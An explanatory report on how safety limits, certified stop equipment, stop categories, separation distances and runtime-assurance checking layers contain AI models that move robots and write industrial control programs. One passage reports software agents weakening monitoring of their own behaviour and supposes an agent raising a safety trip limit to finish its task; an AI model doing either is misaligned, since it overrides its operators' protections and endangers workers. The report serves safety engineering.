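# Safety limits, human approval and stopping rules in AI systems that control robots and industrial machines

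## How AI models move robots and machines, and how this differs from software agents

Engineers use safety limits, human approval and stopping rules to keep computer-controlled machinery from injuring people or damaging itself. A safety limit is a bound that the system must stay within, on a quantity such as speed, force, position or temperature. Human approval means that a step waits for a person's consent. A stopping rule specifies when a machine must halt and what state it should end up in. All three are older than modern AI and were developed for machines that repeat the same task all day. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, put the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, and most robots at work today are still single-purpose machines that paint cars or assemble circuit boards.

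An engineer can list in advance nearly every movement a conventionally programmed robot will make, but cannot do this when an AI model controls the robot. Models now turn camera images and a plain-language instruction into robot movements, machine settings or control programs, and a wrong output can injure someone before anyone has read it. Engineers disagree about where to put limits, human approvals and stops in these systems, and much of the disagreement concerns what happens between the instruction and the motor.

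### From an instruction to a moving arm

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) gives an example from Google DeepMind's work with Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from Apptronik. Told to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf," the robot walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put the can in the green bin.

The orchestrator, at the top of the chain, is a reasoning model that plans the task, calls another model as a tool and tracks progress. Google DeepMind's orchestrator, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (ER stands for embodied reasoning), follows a task until it is done, which can take several minutes and hundreds of decisions. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, it detects success and failure from raw video instead of still snapshots, so it can catch a failure during the movement.

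A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. In the usual design, described in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a visual encoder turns the camera images into features, a language model combines these with the instruction and often with readings from the robot's joints, and an action decoder turns the result into numbers that the robot can use. Formally, the VLA is a probability distribution π(a_t | o_1 … o_t, l), which gives the probability of each action a at time t, given the observations o so far and the instruction l. Most VLAs learn by imitation. Training adjusts the model to make the movements in a large set of recorded demonstrations as probable as possible. This objective has no term for injury, so a VLA with no other training avoids a person's hand only to the extent that it happened to learn this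 from the demonstrations and the web data used before them.

The model outputs an action chunk, a short run of movements produced all at once, which the robot carries out before the model takes in a new image. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026), a survey of robot learning, finds that these movements are nearly always positions, either angles for the joints or a place for the hand. Faster, lower-level controllers turn position into force. A joint servo compares the target with the joint's current position and computes a torque. Another loop turns the torque into a motor current, which the drive regulates. The timings below come from the survey, except for the top row.

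| Level | Output | Typical timing |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The next step of the plan | No fixed rate; whole tasks last minutes |
| VLA | An action chunk | 50–300 milliseconds of computing for 0.5–2 seconds of movement |
| Joint servo | A torque for each joint | Up to 1,000 times a second |
| Motor drive | A current | Faster still |

A legged robot often needs one more layer of control. *CLIFT* (2026) adapts a Google DeepMind vision-language-action (VLA) model to the Unitree G1 humanoid. The model sets angles for the arms and hands, but only a walking speed and a heading for the legs. A separate controller converts these outputs into commands for every joint and keeps the robot upright.

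The conversion from position to force matters for safety because a target position doesn't specify how hard to push. If something is in the way, the servo pushes with a torque that grows with the remaining distance until the obstacle gives way or a limit trips, whether the obstacle is a tight-fitting part or a person's forearm. Engineers can soften this response. On arms that measure or control torque well, they can program each joint to behave like a spring, so that a collision produces a bounded force. On stiffer industrial arms, they can add a force sensor at the wrist and shift the target when the sensor detects contact. Few vision-language-action models (VLAs) output anything about stiffness, so engineers mostly have to build the softer response into the layers below the model.

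### Why the robot is partly blind

A robot could in principle take a new image before every command, but computing the actions takes too long. At 50 commands a second, each command lasts 20 milliseconds. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) reports that π0, a VLA from 2024, needs 76 milliseconds on a fast graphics card to generate its actions, not counting delays from the network or from preparing the images. The motors therefore follow commands from one chunk while the model computes the next.

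The drawback is that a whole chunk is based on one observation. If a person reaches into the workspace just afterwards, the camera records the hand, but the image doesn't affect the robot's motion until the next chunk. Until then, only the servo responds to disturbances, and it does so by holding the robot to the commanded path. In *CLIFT*, the chunk lasts 1.6 seconds, and the model plans again only after the robot has carried it out. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 2.4 metres in that time.

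Engineers can shorten the blind period, when the robot moves without responding to new camera images. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) distinguishes the number of actions that a model predicts from the number that the robot executes before the model predicts again. The model may predict fifty actions and the robot may execute only ten. The robot then reacts sooner, but the model runs more often, and the robot switches more often between independently generated chunks, which can make it jerk. A method called real-time chunking computes the next chunk while the current one is still running. For fifty actions at 50 a second, *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) puts the resulting reaction time at 50–70 milliseconds, compared with 1,000 for the full chunk. An obstacle that appears just after one camera image isn't captured until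 the next, so the worst case is closer to double. That is still a large improvement, and it means engineers can mostly choose how long the blind period lasts. A shorter blind period doesn't ensure that the model responds correctly to the new image.

Computing speed also limits general-purpose language models. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese press report on early experiments with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, describes a similar division of labour, in which the model outputs positions for the robot's hand and a conventional calculation finds the joint angles. When an experimenter let the model control a four-legged robot's gait directly at 50 commands a second, the run lasted five seconds because the model could not compute fast enough.

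### Programs and settings for industrial plants

In factories, the chain often ends in a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that switches and regulates machines in a plant. It works in short, repeating cycles called scans. In each scan it reads the sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs. A language model can write that program. It can also propose settings for a plant that is already running, such as a new furnace temperature or conveyor speed, and the existing control loops then bring the plant to the new value. In both cases the model produces text, which someone has time to check before the machines act on it, unlike an action chunk.

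*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a gripper and a lift to illustrate why checking a model-written program is harder than it looks. A model wrote a program that closes the gripper, waits a fixed time and raises the lift. The steps are in the right order and the code runs, but if the gripper takes a little longer than the wait, still within its normal range, the lift rises without the workpiece. The program should have waited for a sensor to confirm the grip.

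To find such faults, Kim and colleagues ran AI-written programs against a simulated plant that feeds sensor readings back at every scan. They tested 100 tasks under various operating conditions, for 473 cases in total. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of both the easy and the medium cases, but in only 25% of the hard ones, where independent jobs share the same equipment. They separately counted safety violations, which were conflicting outputs, forbidden movements, or operation without an interlock (a condition that blocks a movement until it is safe). A program can finish its task and still commit a violation, so the success rate alone is a poor measure of safety. Among the hard cases where GPT-5.5's program got as far as running the plant, violations occurred in 65% of those about moving devices and 32% of those about handling material.

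In one case, an AI workflow generated both a program and a set of formal properties to check it against. The program passed the check but got stuck in the simulated plant. Both the program and the properties required confirmation that a receiver had the workpiece before the gripper let go, but in the plant the gripper has to let go first. This resembles what safety engineers call a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both the controller and the protection meant to catch it.

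The percentages probably understate what AI can do now. Each model had one attempt per program, without tools or a chance to run and revise the code, and OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.5. But four published workflows that add steps for generating and verifying code did not consistently improve results in the plant. The simulator also leaves out contact forces, so it cannot detect when the gripper crushes a part.

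### How far the models have come

Robot control improved quickly during 2026. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July. *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, from humanoid.guide, reports that a pair of arms with simple grippers succeeded in 74% of general pick-and-place attempts and 90% of precise insertions. Five-fingered hands did much worse on most tasks, succeeding 36% of the time at screwing in a light bulb and 32% at using a dustpan, though they reached 92% at unscrewing a bulb.

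Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on 10 November. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports success rates 30% to 100% higher than those of earlier models across more than 200 tasks. It also describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, in which Apollo 2 robots picked loose metal brackets and placed them in designated containers. The orchestrator followed the workflow, the VLA moved the arms and hands, and the robots succeeded 96% of the time. The trial was a proof of concept, and 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, their duration or the pace of the line. Without the number of attempts, it is hard to judge how strong the evidence for the 96% rate is.

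Models without a special robot architecture have overtaken dedicated ones on some measures. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 by writing and running code. Each model had five practice episodes on each of ten tasks, then attempted ten new scenes per task, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Results varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time on the toy piano, abacus and conveyor part-fitting tasks. Across all models, five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

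Physical robots are harder to control, but AI models are getting better at this too. The robotics firm XDOF tested GPT-6.2 Astra on two-armed robots, running each of sixteen tasks thirty times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) gives the average success rate as 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second on its index of robot skill, but finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

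Even models far more reliable than this would make frequent mistakes. Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time, which would still make 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 mistakes a day. It would need to be 99.99% reliable to make only one mistake a day, and about 99.99996% reliable to make only one in a working year of 250 days. Most mistakes will be minor, such as dropping a bracket. But if even one in a thousand endangered somebody, the 99% robot would cause a dangerous event every ten days, and a plant with ten such robots would have one every day. No success rate recorded so far for these models is close to high enough to eliminate this problem, so the people who deploy them need ways to make the remaining errors harmless.

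### What changes when the agent has a body

A software agent is an AI model that acts through computer programs, for example by editing files, sending messages or running code. Developers contain such agents with test environments, backups, permissions and logs. Five differences between software and machines affect how well these methods work for AI models that control machines.

The most obvious difference between robots and software agents is that a robot can cause physical harm that cannot be undone. A developer can run a software agent on a copy of the data and discard the copy if the result is bad, but no backup can reverse an injury such as a crushed finger. Li and colleagues note that a content filter cannot correct a misapplied surgical tool after the fact.

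Momentum and delay also separate robots from software agents. Most programs stop when someone stops them, but a robot arm carrying a heavy load keeps moving while its brakes take hold. By the time a command reaches the arm, the scene may also differ from the image the command was based on. Safety checks have to fit into the same short interval, and Li and colleagues note that a check that takes too long can make a correct decision useless.

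A robot's information about its surroundings is also often less certain than a software agent's. A software agent can read the exact contents of a file, but a robot has to estimate the position of an object such as a cup from camera images, and glare or a person blocking the view can make that estimate wrong. Any check that relies on the same cameras is subject to the same errors. For example, a rule to stay half a metre away from people keeps the robot half a metre from where the software estimates they are, which may not be where they actually are.

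Harm also depends on context. A robot can tilt a kettle over a cup or over somebody's hand with the same joint angles, speeds and forces. A danger that depends on what things are and mean is called a semantic hazard, and a limit on speed or force does not prevent it.

Finally, a robot or industrial machine can hurt people by stopping. A software agent that stops usually leaves things as they were, but a humanoid robot whose motors shut off falls over, perhaps onto someone, and a controller that switches off a cooling pump may cause the accident it was meant to prevent.

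This contrast has limits, because software agents also take irreversible actions. They can leak a password, make a payment that may be unrecoverable, or delete a database that has no backup. They also act on stale or mistaken information, and whether deleting a folder is harmful depends entirely on what the folder is for. Robots can reverse some actions, such as by putting the watering can back on the table, and a light, slow arm can do only limited damage whatever its model outputs. The two categories also overlap. The controllers in the humanoid test were coding agents operating a body, and an AI-written PLC program is a text file until someone loads it. The difference that holds up best is that a developer can usually pause a software agent while someone decides what to do, whereas physical events such as a falling load continue in the meantime.

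### Four views of where safety belongs

There are four views on how to protect people from such a system. They are compatible in practice, and Parada describes Google DeepMind's approach as layered, combining traditional physical safety measures with AI safety frameworks. The views differ on which layer must keep people safe when the others fail.

One view is that safety belongs in certified equipment outside the model, which must work however badly the model behaves. This equipment performs safety functions, such as stopping the machine when a person enters its work area. A function counts as a safety function if its failure would raise the risk of injury. Equipment is safety-rated if it has been designed and assessed to meet a stated, very low rate of dangerous failure. A safety function triggers a protective stop automatically, while a person triggers an emergency stop by hand. The aim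 is to bring the machine to a safe state, the condition it should reach when something goes wrong, which is not always a standstill.

Others want a layer between the model and the motors that checks the model's commands and corrects or rejects them. This layer may be a safety filter, which changes a proposed command as little as possible so that it stays within the safety limits, or a runtime monitor, which watches the working system and raises an alarm or hands over control when behaviour looks wrong. When the main controller is rejected, a simpler, trusted fallback controller takes over.

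A third group argues that the model itself must recognize danger, because equipment that measures only distance, speed and force cannot detect semantic hazards.

The remaining view is that people must have the final say and the machine must be able to detect when it needs their decision. This requires approval points, where the system must wait for a person to agree before continuing, and an escalation path, which defines how the machine hands a decision to someone else when it is uncertain and what it does while it waits.

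## The view that safety belongs in certified equipment outside the model

Machine-safety engineers design on the assumption that a controller will sometimes do the wrong thing. They assumed this of relays and later of ordinary software, and many see no reason to exempt a vision-language-action (VLA) model. In their view, the model may move the robot, but simple equipment outside the model's control should enforce the limits and stop the machine if one is breached.

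A robot arm might have a laser scanner near the floor that measures the distance to anything approaching. The scanner is wired to a safety controller, a small computer with a short, fixed program and its own power supply. The controller is wired to inputs on the motor drives that shut off torque. The VLA runs on another computer outside this chain, so if a person comes too close, the arm stops regardless of the action chunk the VLA has just produced. Engineers normally have the chain carry a voltage while everything is in order, and losing that voltage stops the machine, so a cut cable also stops the arm.

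This arrangement is attractive because it requires little knowledge of the model. An engineer only has to check a scanner and a short program against the inputs that matter. The developer can also retrain or replace the model without reopening that assessment, as long as the arm, its loads and its top speed stay the same. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, covers this use of non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, and treats AI inside a safety function as a separate case. The title of an EHS Today trade article, *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), expresses the strict version of the view.

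### Design first, then guards, then warnings

ISO 12100, the general standard for designing safe machinery, ranks protective measures in three steps, and a scanner does not belong to the first. A designer moves down a step only where the measures above it are impracticable or leave too much risk. The edition in force dates from 2010. According to IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, two drafts of a new edition were voted down and a third came out in August 2026. The order of the steps has stayed the same throughout the revision.

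The top step is inherently safe design, which removes or reduces a hazard by changing the machine itself. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the second of the rejected drafts, explains why it comes first: "even well-designed safeguarding can fail or be defeated", and people may not follow instructions, whereas a property of the machine is likely to last. A designer can make a gap too narrow for a finger to enter, or too wide to crush one. Weaker motors limit the force. Reducing mass or speed lowers the kinetic energy, ½mv², and reducing speed has more effect because it is squared. An arm with 10 kilograms of moving mass has 5 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre a second and about 0.3 joules at a quarter of that speed.

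These measures suit an untrusted model particularly well. If a motor and its gearing cannot exert more than 50 newtons, no output from a VLA will make them exceed that limit.

Safeguarding comes next, for hazards that the design cannot remove without making the machine useless. It includes fences, gates that stop the machine when opened, and sensors such as the laser scanner. ISO also puts the emergency stop at this level, as a complementary measure, which makes sense because the stop works only if a person sees the danger and reaches the button in time.

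Warnings, training and instructions come last and deal with the risk that remains. ISO does not let designers use them in place of a safer design or a guard, and it tells designers to take into account that training and workplace rules are less reliable than technical measures. The ranking does not cover a line in a model's prompt telling it to keep away from people, but such a line is more like a warning label than a fence because it protects people only when the model follows it.

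### How often the protection may fail

BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines a dangerous failure as one that prevents a safety function, such as a protective stop, from operating when required, or makes it less likely to operate. A scanner that stops the robot for no reason has also failed, but the failure is not dangerous under this definition.

ISO 13849, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, sorts safety functions into five performance levels, from a (the lowest) to e, by their average rate of dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61508, a broader standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). The two scales correspond as follows, with the rates converted to years of continuous running.

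| ISO 13849 | IEC 61508 | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | SIL 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| none | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

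Designers pick the level according to the risk, which they judge by how badly the machine could hurt someone, how often people come within its reach, and whether a person could get out of the way. An AI model probably makes it harder to get out of the way. Workers learn to dodge a machine that repeats one movement all day, but they can't learn to dodge one whose next movement they cannot predict.

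IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the 2011 edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218 required level d for all safety-related control functions, while the 2025 edition sets a default level for each function. The default is level d for a protective stop and for the function that holds the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres a second, and level c for an emergency stop. Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard are a separate class, usually with level b. Designers can depart from a default if they carry out a fuller risk assessment.

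Engineers reach the higher levels by duplicating parts and having the equipment test itself. If either of two separate channels can stop the machine, a single fault does not disable the protection, and the self-test should reveal that fault before a second one occurs. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025), a German handbook on ISO 13849, includes a worked example of a paper-cutting guillotine whose two-channel control logic reaches level e. The two channels differ in design to prevent a single cause from making both fail.

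These rates explain why engineers who hold this view worry little about how often a model errs. The robot described earlier acted as intended 99% of the time and still caused a dangerous event every ten days, or 25 in a working year of 250 days. If it also had a protective stop that responded to all such events, the stop's worst failure rate under level d would be one per million hours. With the robot working eight hours a day, a stop with that rate would fail dangerously 2,000 × 0.000001 = 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years. Each failure leads to at most one accident before somebody discovers it, so accidents cannot happen more often than that. This limit would stay the same even if the model made ten times as many mistakes.

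The calculation differs for protection that rarely has to act, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. IEC 61508 rates such protection by its failures per demand, meaning per occasion on which it has to work. A SIL 1 function may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 demands, and each further level divides those rates by ten. If the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once in ten years, and a SIL 2 shutdown fails at most once in 100 demands, an accident happens at most once in 1,000 years. An AI model that sets the plant's temperatures could invalidate this calculation by causing dangerous pressure every month. DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1 (July 2023)*, from the German accident insurers, puts the boundary between low and high demand at once a year, so engineers would have to reassess the shutdown by its failures per hour. Engineers who distrust the model therefore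 also have to assume that the protection will be needed often.

The rates cover only random hardware faults, such as a relay contact that welds shut. The software company itemis notes that nobody can meaningfully assign a probability to an error in the software or the specification, so IEC 61508 sets requirements for the development process at each level. The once-in-500-years figure assumes that the engineers specified the right stop. A team can meet the development requirements for a few hundred lines of fixed logic. It is much harder to see how anyone would meet them for a VLA, whose behaviour comes from learned parameters and not from a specification that a reviewer could check line by line.

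### Three ways of stopping

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop by what happens to the power. Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* matches each category to a function built into modern motor drives.

| Stop category | What happens | Drive function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | Safe torque off (STO) |
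| 1 | The drives brake the machine under control, then the power goes off | Safe stop 1 (SS1) |
| 2 | The drives brake the machine under control and stay powered to hold it in position | Safe stop 2 (SS2) |

A category 0 stop relies on the fewest working parts. The *Glossary* of Universal Robots, a maker of light robot arms, describes each joint braking as fast as it can, which may take the arm off its programmed path. The company uses this stop when the arm exceeds a safety limit or when the safety-related part of the control system has a fault, because a faulty system can't be relied on for a controlled stop. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path while it slows down, which is better if the arm is reaching into a machine or carrying something that could swing. A category 2 stop suits short interruptions. The arm holds its position precisely and can resume as soon as the person has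 left, but it is still under power, so the drive must keep checking that the arm is not moving.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. JVL, a motor manufacturer, quotes a rule that an emergency stop must override every other function in every operating mode. A motor without power stops holding up its load. *Safe motion standard EN 61800-5-2* therefore recommends extra measures, such as a mechanical brake, wherever an outside force, usually gravity, could move the machine. A brake on each joint solves this problem for an arm on a fixed base, but not for a two-legged robot, which can fall when it loses power.

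Drives can also enforce limits while the machine is running. ABB's *Typical safety functions* describes safely-limited speed, in which the drive monitors the motor and stops it if the speed passes a set value. The ordinary controller has to slow the motor to the limit, and the safety function stops the motor if the controller fails. Designers leave a margin because the motor can keep accelerating until the drive reacts. If an arm is accelerating at 5 metres per second squared and the drive takes 20 milliseconds to react, an arm that crosses a limit of 0.25 metres per second will reach 0.35 metres per second before it begins to slow.

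A torque limit works similarly. It caps how hard the servo can push against an obstacle, even if the VLA keeps commanding a position on the far side of someone's arm.

### Keeping people at a distance

Many robots now work without a fence. ISO 10218:2025 has absorbed an earlier specification for such robots, including a method called speed and separation monitoring. Sensors measure how far away the nearest person is, and the robot slows down or stops so that it is standing still before that person can reach it. The required distance has to cover everything that happens between the moment the person comes too close and the moment the robot is at rest:

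S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + d_s + C

Here v_h is the person's walking speed and v_r the robot's speed towards the person. The system takes t_r seconds to detect the person and start braking, and the robot then needs t_s seconds and d_s metres to stop. C is an allowance for errors in the measured positions and for how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot moving at 1.0 metre a second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then takes 0.4 seconds to stop. The person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres in that time. The robot covers 0.1 metres before it starts to brake and 0.2 metres while braking. Adding 0.2 metres for the allowances gives a total of 1.3 metres.

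If an AI model detects the person from camera images and this adds one second, the reaction time becomes 1.1 seconds. The person then covers 1.6 × 1.5 = 2.4 metres, and the robot moves 1.1 metres before it brakes. With the same braking distance and allowances, the total is 3.9 metres. Tripling the distance makes the area people must stay out of nine times as large, and few factories could spare that much space.

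Delay alone does not rule out models, however. Each extra second adds 2.6 metres to the required distance, the sum of the two speeds, so a model that responds in 50 to 70 milliseconds, as VLAs with real-time chunking can, would add only 13 to 18 centimetres. The harder problem is that the formula assumes the sensor will detect the person. Safety-rated scanners come with a stated failure rate for detection, which AI models generally lack. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, written about Gemini Robotics 1.5, says that the models can detect people entering the robot's operating area and are designed to stop work when this happens. It acknowledges that "this feature is not a guaranteed safety-rated system" and makes the customer responsible for using the models and equipment safely.

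Testing could in principle supply the missing number. To show with 95% confidence that a detector fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, a tester needs about three million hours of operation without such a failure. That would take a single robot more than 300 years. A fleet of a thousand could do it in about four months of continuous running, which is feasible for a large company. But the result would hold only for conditions like those of the test, and a developer who retrained the model would need a reason to think the result still applied.

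### Limits on contact

Where people and robots share a small space, even a distance of 1.3 metres may be too much. The alternative in ISO 10218:2025 is power and force limiting, which allows some contact between the robot and people but keeps it below the threshold of injury. According to IBF Solutions, the limits differ depending on whether the robot pushes a body part that is free to move away or traps one, such as a hand clamped against a table.

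Force alone is not enough to judge the danger, so the standard also limits pressure. A push of 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram bag, exerts a pressure of 5 newtons per square centimetre when spread over 20 square centimetres of padding. The same push exerts 500 newtons per square centimetre through the edge of a metal bracket with a contact area of perhaps a fifth of a square centimetre.

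This approach is difficult to apply to general-purpose robots. An engineer can assess a known gripper holding a known bracket, and the assessment remains valid while the robot handles only that bracket. If a robot controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) model can pick up whatever it finds on the table, the designer has to assume it is holding the sharpest object it might pick up, limit what is within its reach, or set the force so low that the robot can't do much of its useful work.

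### Keeping the limits out of the model's reach

None of this equipment protects anyone if the model can change its settings. A VLA that outputs only joint positions cannot do this, but an orchestrator with access to the plant network or an AI agent that writes PLC programs might be able to. Even without ill intent, an agent told to stop a conveyor from tripping could do so by raising the limit that trips it. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its software agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own behaviour. This is a good reason to keep a machine's limits where no model can edit them.

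This separation is most convincing when it is physical, because software cannot reconfigure a mechanical end stop or a motor too weak to hurt anyone. Most modern safety controllers are programmable, though, so their protection depends on who can load a program. The ISO draft requires measures against unauthorized changes to safety-related software and suggests locked ports and an isolated network. It allows remote updates to safety parameters only after confirmation that they create no hazard. For a plant that uses AI agents, the obvious precaution is to give the agents no credentials for the safety controller and to require a person at the machine for any change to the controller.

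The draft also required designers to identify where safety-related functions are not separated from the machine's other functions, and how much access someone could get to them. IBF Solutions notes that the third draft, from August 2026, drops this passage. On this view, that is a step backwards, because separation and access matter more when a model has wide access to a plant's software than they did in 2010.

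### Limits that vary with the zone and the task

Critics reply that this kind of equipment was developed for factories and is less suitable elsewhere. In Control Engineering's *How to create a physical AI security, safety framework*, the functional-safety expert Sunil Doddi calls IEC 61508 an excellent starting point but argues that fixed rules may be inadequate in changing surroundings, and prefers an adaptive approach. Doddi cites viral videos, including one of a robot that became violently unstable because it was programmed to keep its balance above all else, and another of a robot stepping on a child's foot. The first is weak evidence against safety limits, since a goal in the robot's own control program caused the instability and a separate cap on force or speed might have contained it. The second is harder to answer, because a heavy robot can crush a foot even when moving slowly.

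The broader complaint is that such limits make a robot too slow to be worth having. At 250 millimetres a second, an arm takes four seconds to reach across a metre of worktop. In a kitchen three metres square, a robot that must stop whenever someone comes within 1.3 metres would be stopped for much of dinner time. Such limits may also fail to make anyone safer, because people have an incentive to bypass a protective measure that slows production or is hard to use, according to ISO's own draft.

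But a certified limit can still depend on the situation. Motion Control Tips, a trade publication, notes that safely-limited speed can work with more than one speed limit, and inmotion's *Cobot Safety* describes cells that combine several methods, such as force limiting during production and a monitored stop during maintenance. If the robot in the example slows to 0.25 metres a second and brakes equally hard, it stops in 0.1 seconds over little more than a centimetre, and the distance required by the separation formula falls from 1.3 metres to about 0.56. The robot can therefore run at full speed in an empty room, slow down in good time when somebody walks in, and stop only when that person comes within that shorter distance. This takes a scanner and a few fixed rules, with no judgement by the model.

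It matters what selects the limit, because a VLA that can raise its own top speed when it decides that nobody is near controls the limit again. Safety engineers would leave that choice to a scanner, a door switch or a selector that a person can lock. The model can still be allowed to request a lower limit at any time, but never a higher one. A model that recognizes a toddler could then slow the robot further, and a mistake would waste time without removing any protection.

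This scheme suits factories, where someone has already drawn the zones and listed the tasks. A home has no zones or task list, and its furniture moves. The family would also have to accept a robot that is weak, light and padded whenever people are close. That may be acceptable for folding laundry or clearing a table, but it rules out lifting a person out of bed. Lifting requires a lot of force in direct contact with the body, and slightly more force than the job needs may be enough to injure the person.

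## The view that a checking layer should correct the model's commands

A fixed cap on speed or force must suit the worst case the designer can foresee, so it slows the robot down the rest of the time. Control theorists, who study the mathematics of steering physical systems, prefer a boundary that depends on what the robot is doing. An arm may move fast when it has plenty of room to brake, but must slow down as that room shrinks. A capable but unproven model may issue any command within the boundary. A small component between the model and the motors enforces the boundary, and engineers focus their proofs on that component.

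The general name for this approach is runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a checking layer that reads the robot's state and the model's command, then outputs the safe command closest to the model's. It works the same way whatever produces the original command, whether a neural network, a human pilot or something else, so it needs no new verification when engineers retrain the model. The same is true of a laser scanner wired to a stop, but a robot with a checking layer can often continue its task after a correction.

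### A trusted fallback and a switch

Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University described an early version of such a layer, the Simplex architecture, in 1995. It has an advanced controller, a fallback controller simple enough to verify, and a decision module that chooses between them in every control cycle. For a robot arm, a VLA could be the advanced controller, and the fallback could be a program that brakes the arm.

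The decision module must act before the robot breaks a limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which currently satisfy every limit, from recoverable states, in which the fallback can also keep the system within the limits from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

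An arm that brakes at *a* metres per second squared needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop from speed *v*, so with *d* metres left it can recover only if its speed is at most √(2*ad*). The arm in the earlier example stopped from 1.0 metre a second in 0.4 seconds, which is a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared. With 0.2 metres left, it can recover from speeds up to 1.0 metre a second, but with 0.1 metres left the limit falls to about 0.7 metres a second.

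The switch also needs a margin, because the decision module checks only at intervals. One common method, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, is to shrink the recoverable region by the most the state could change in one interval. With 20 checks a second, an arm moving steadily at 1.0 metre a second covers 0.05 metres between checks, so the fallback has to take over with 0.25 metres left.

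A simple formula like this is rarely available for a machine with dozens of joints. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which the decision module simulates the fallback from the state that the model's next command would produce. The module passes the command on if the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a state where the machine can safely remain, such as standstill for a wheeled robot or a holding circle for an aircraft. Engineers then don't have to map the whole recoverable region in advance, but prediction errors grow as the simulated path gets longer.

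Simulation also lets a system use a fallback that nobody has verified. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), the decision module checks each recovery plan while the system runs. If the fallback fails to produce a new plan that passes, the system follows the last plan that did. Mehmood and colleagues proved this arrangement safe and used it to prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes output unsafe commands.

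The system needs a separate rule for returning control to the model, or it may switch back and forth between the model and the fallback. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) has the fallback keep control until the system has settled. It allows some switches in quick succession if the average time between switches is long enough.

More recent work tries to make the fallback take over less often. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) certify pieces of the recoverable region at design time. The decision module then combines the pieces that fit the current conditions, and it can also choose among several fallbacks. On a real wheeled robot, this system shielded a controller that had learned by imitating demonstrations, as most VLAs do. Each decision took 0.028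 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control cycle. But the robot was following a path, and the analysis needed only its distance from the path and its heading error to describe its state, while a humanoid handling objects needs many more variables.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. If all three parts share an operating system and it crashes, the fallback may crash too. The obvious remedy for this common-cause failure is to run the fallback and the decision module on separate hardware, as in the certified equipment described earlier.

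### Trimming a command instead of replacing it

Switching can overcorrect. If a model commands an arm to move slightly too fast, a Simplex system may respond with full braking. A safety filter avoids this by correcting the command, usually with a control barrier function.

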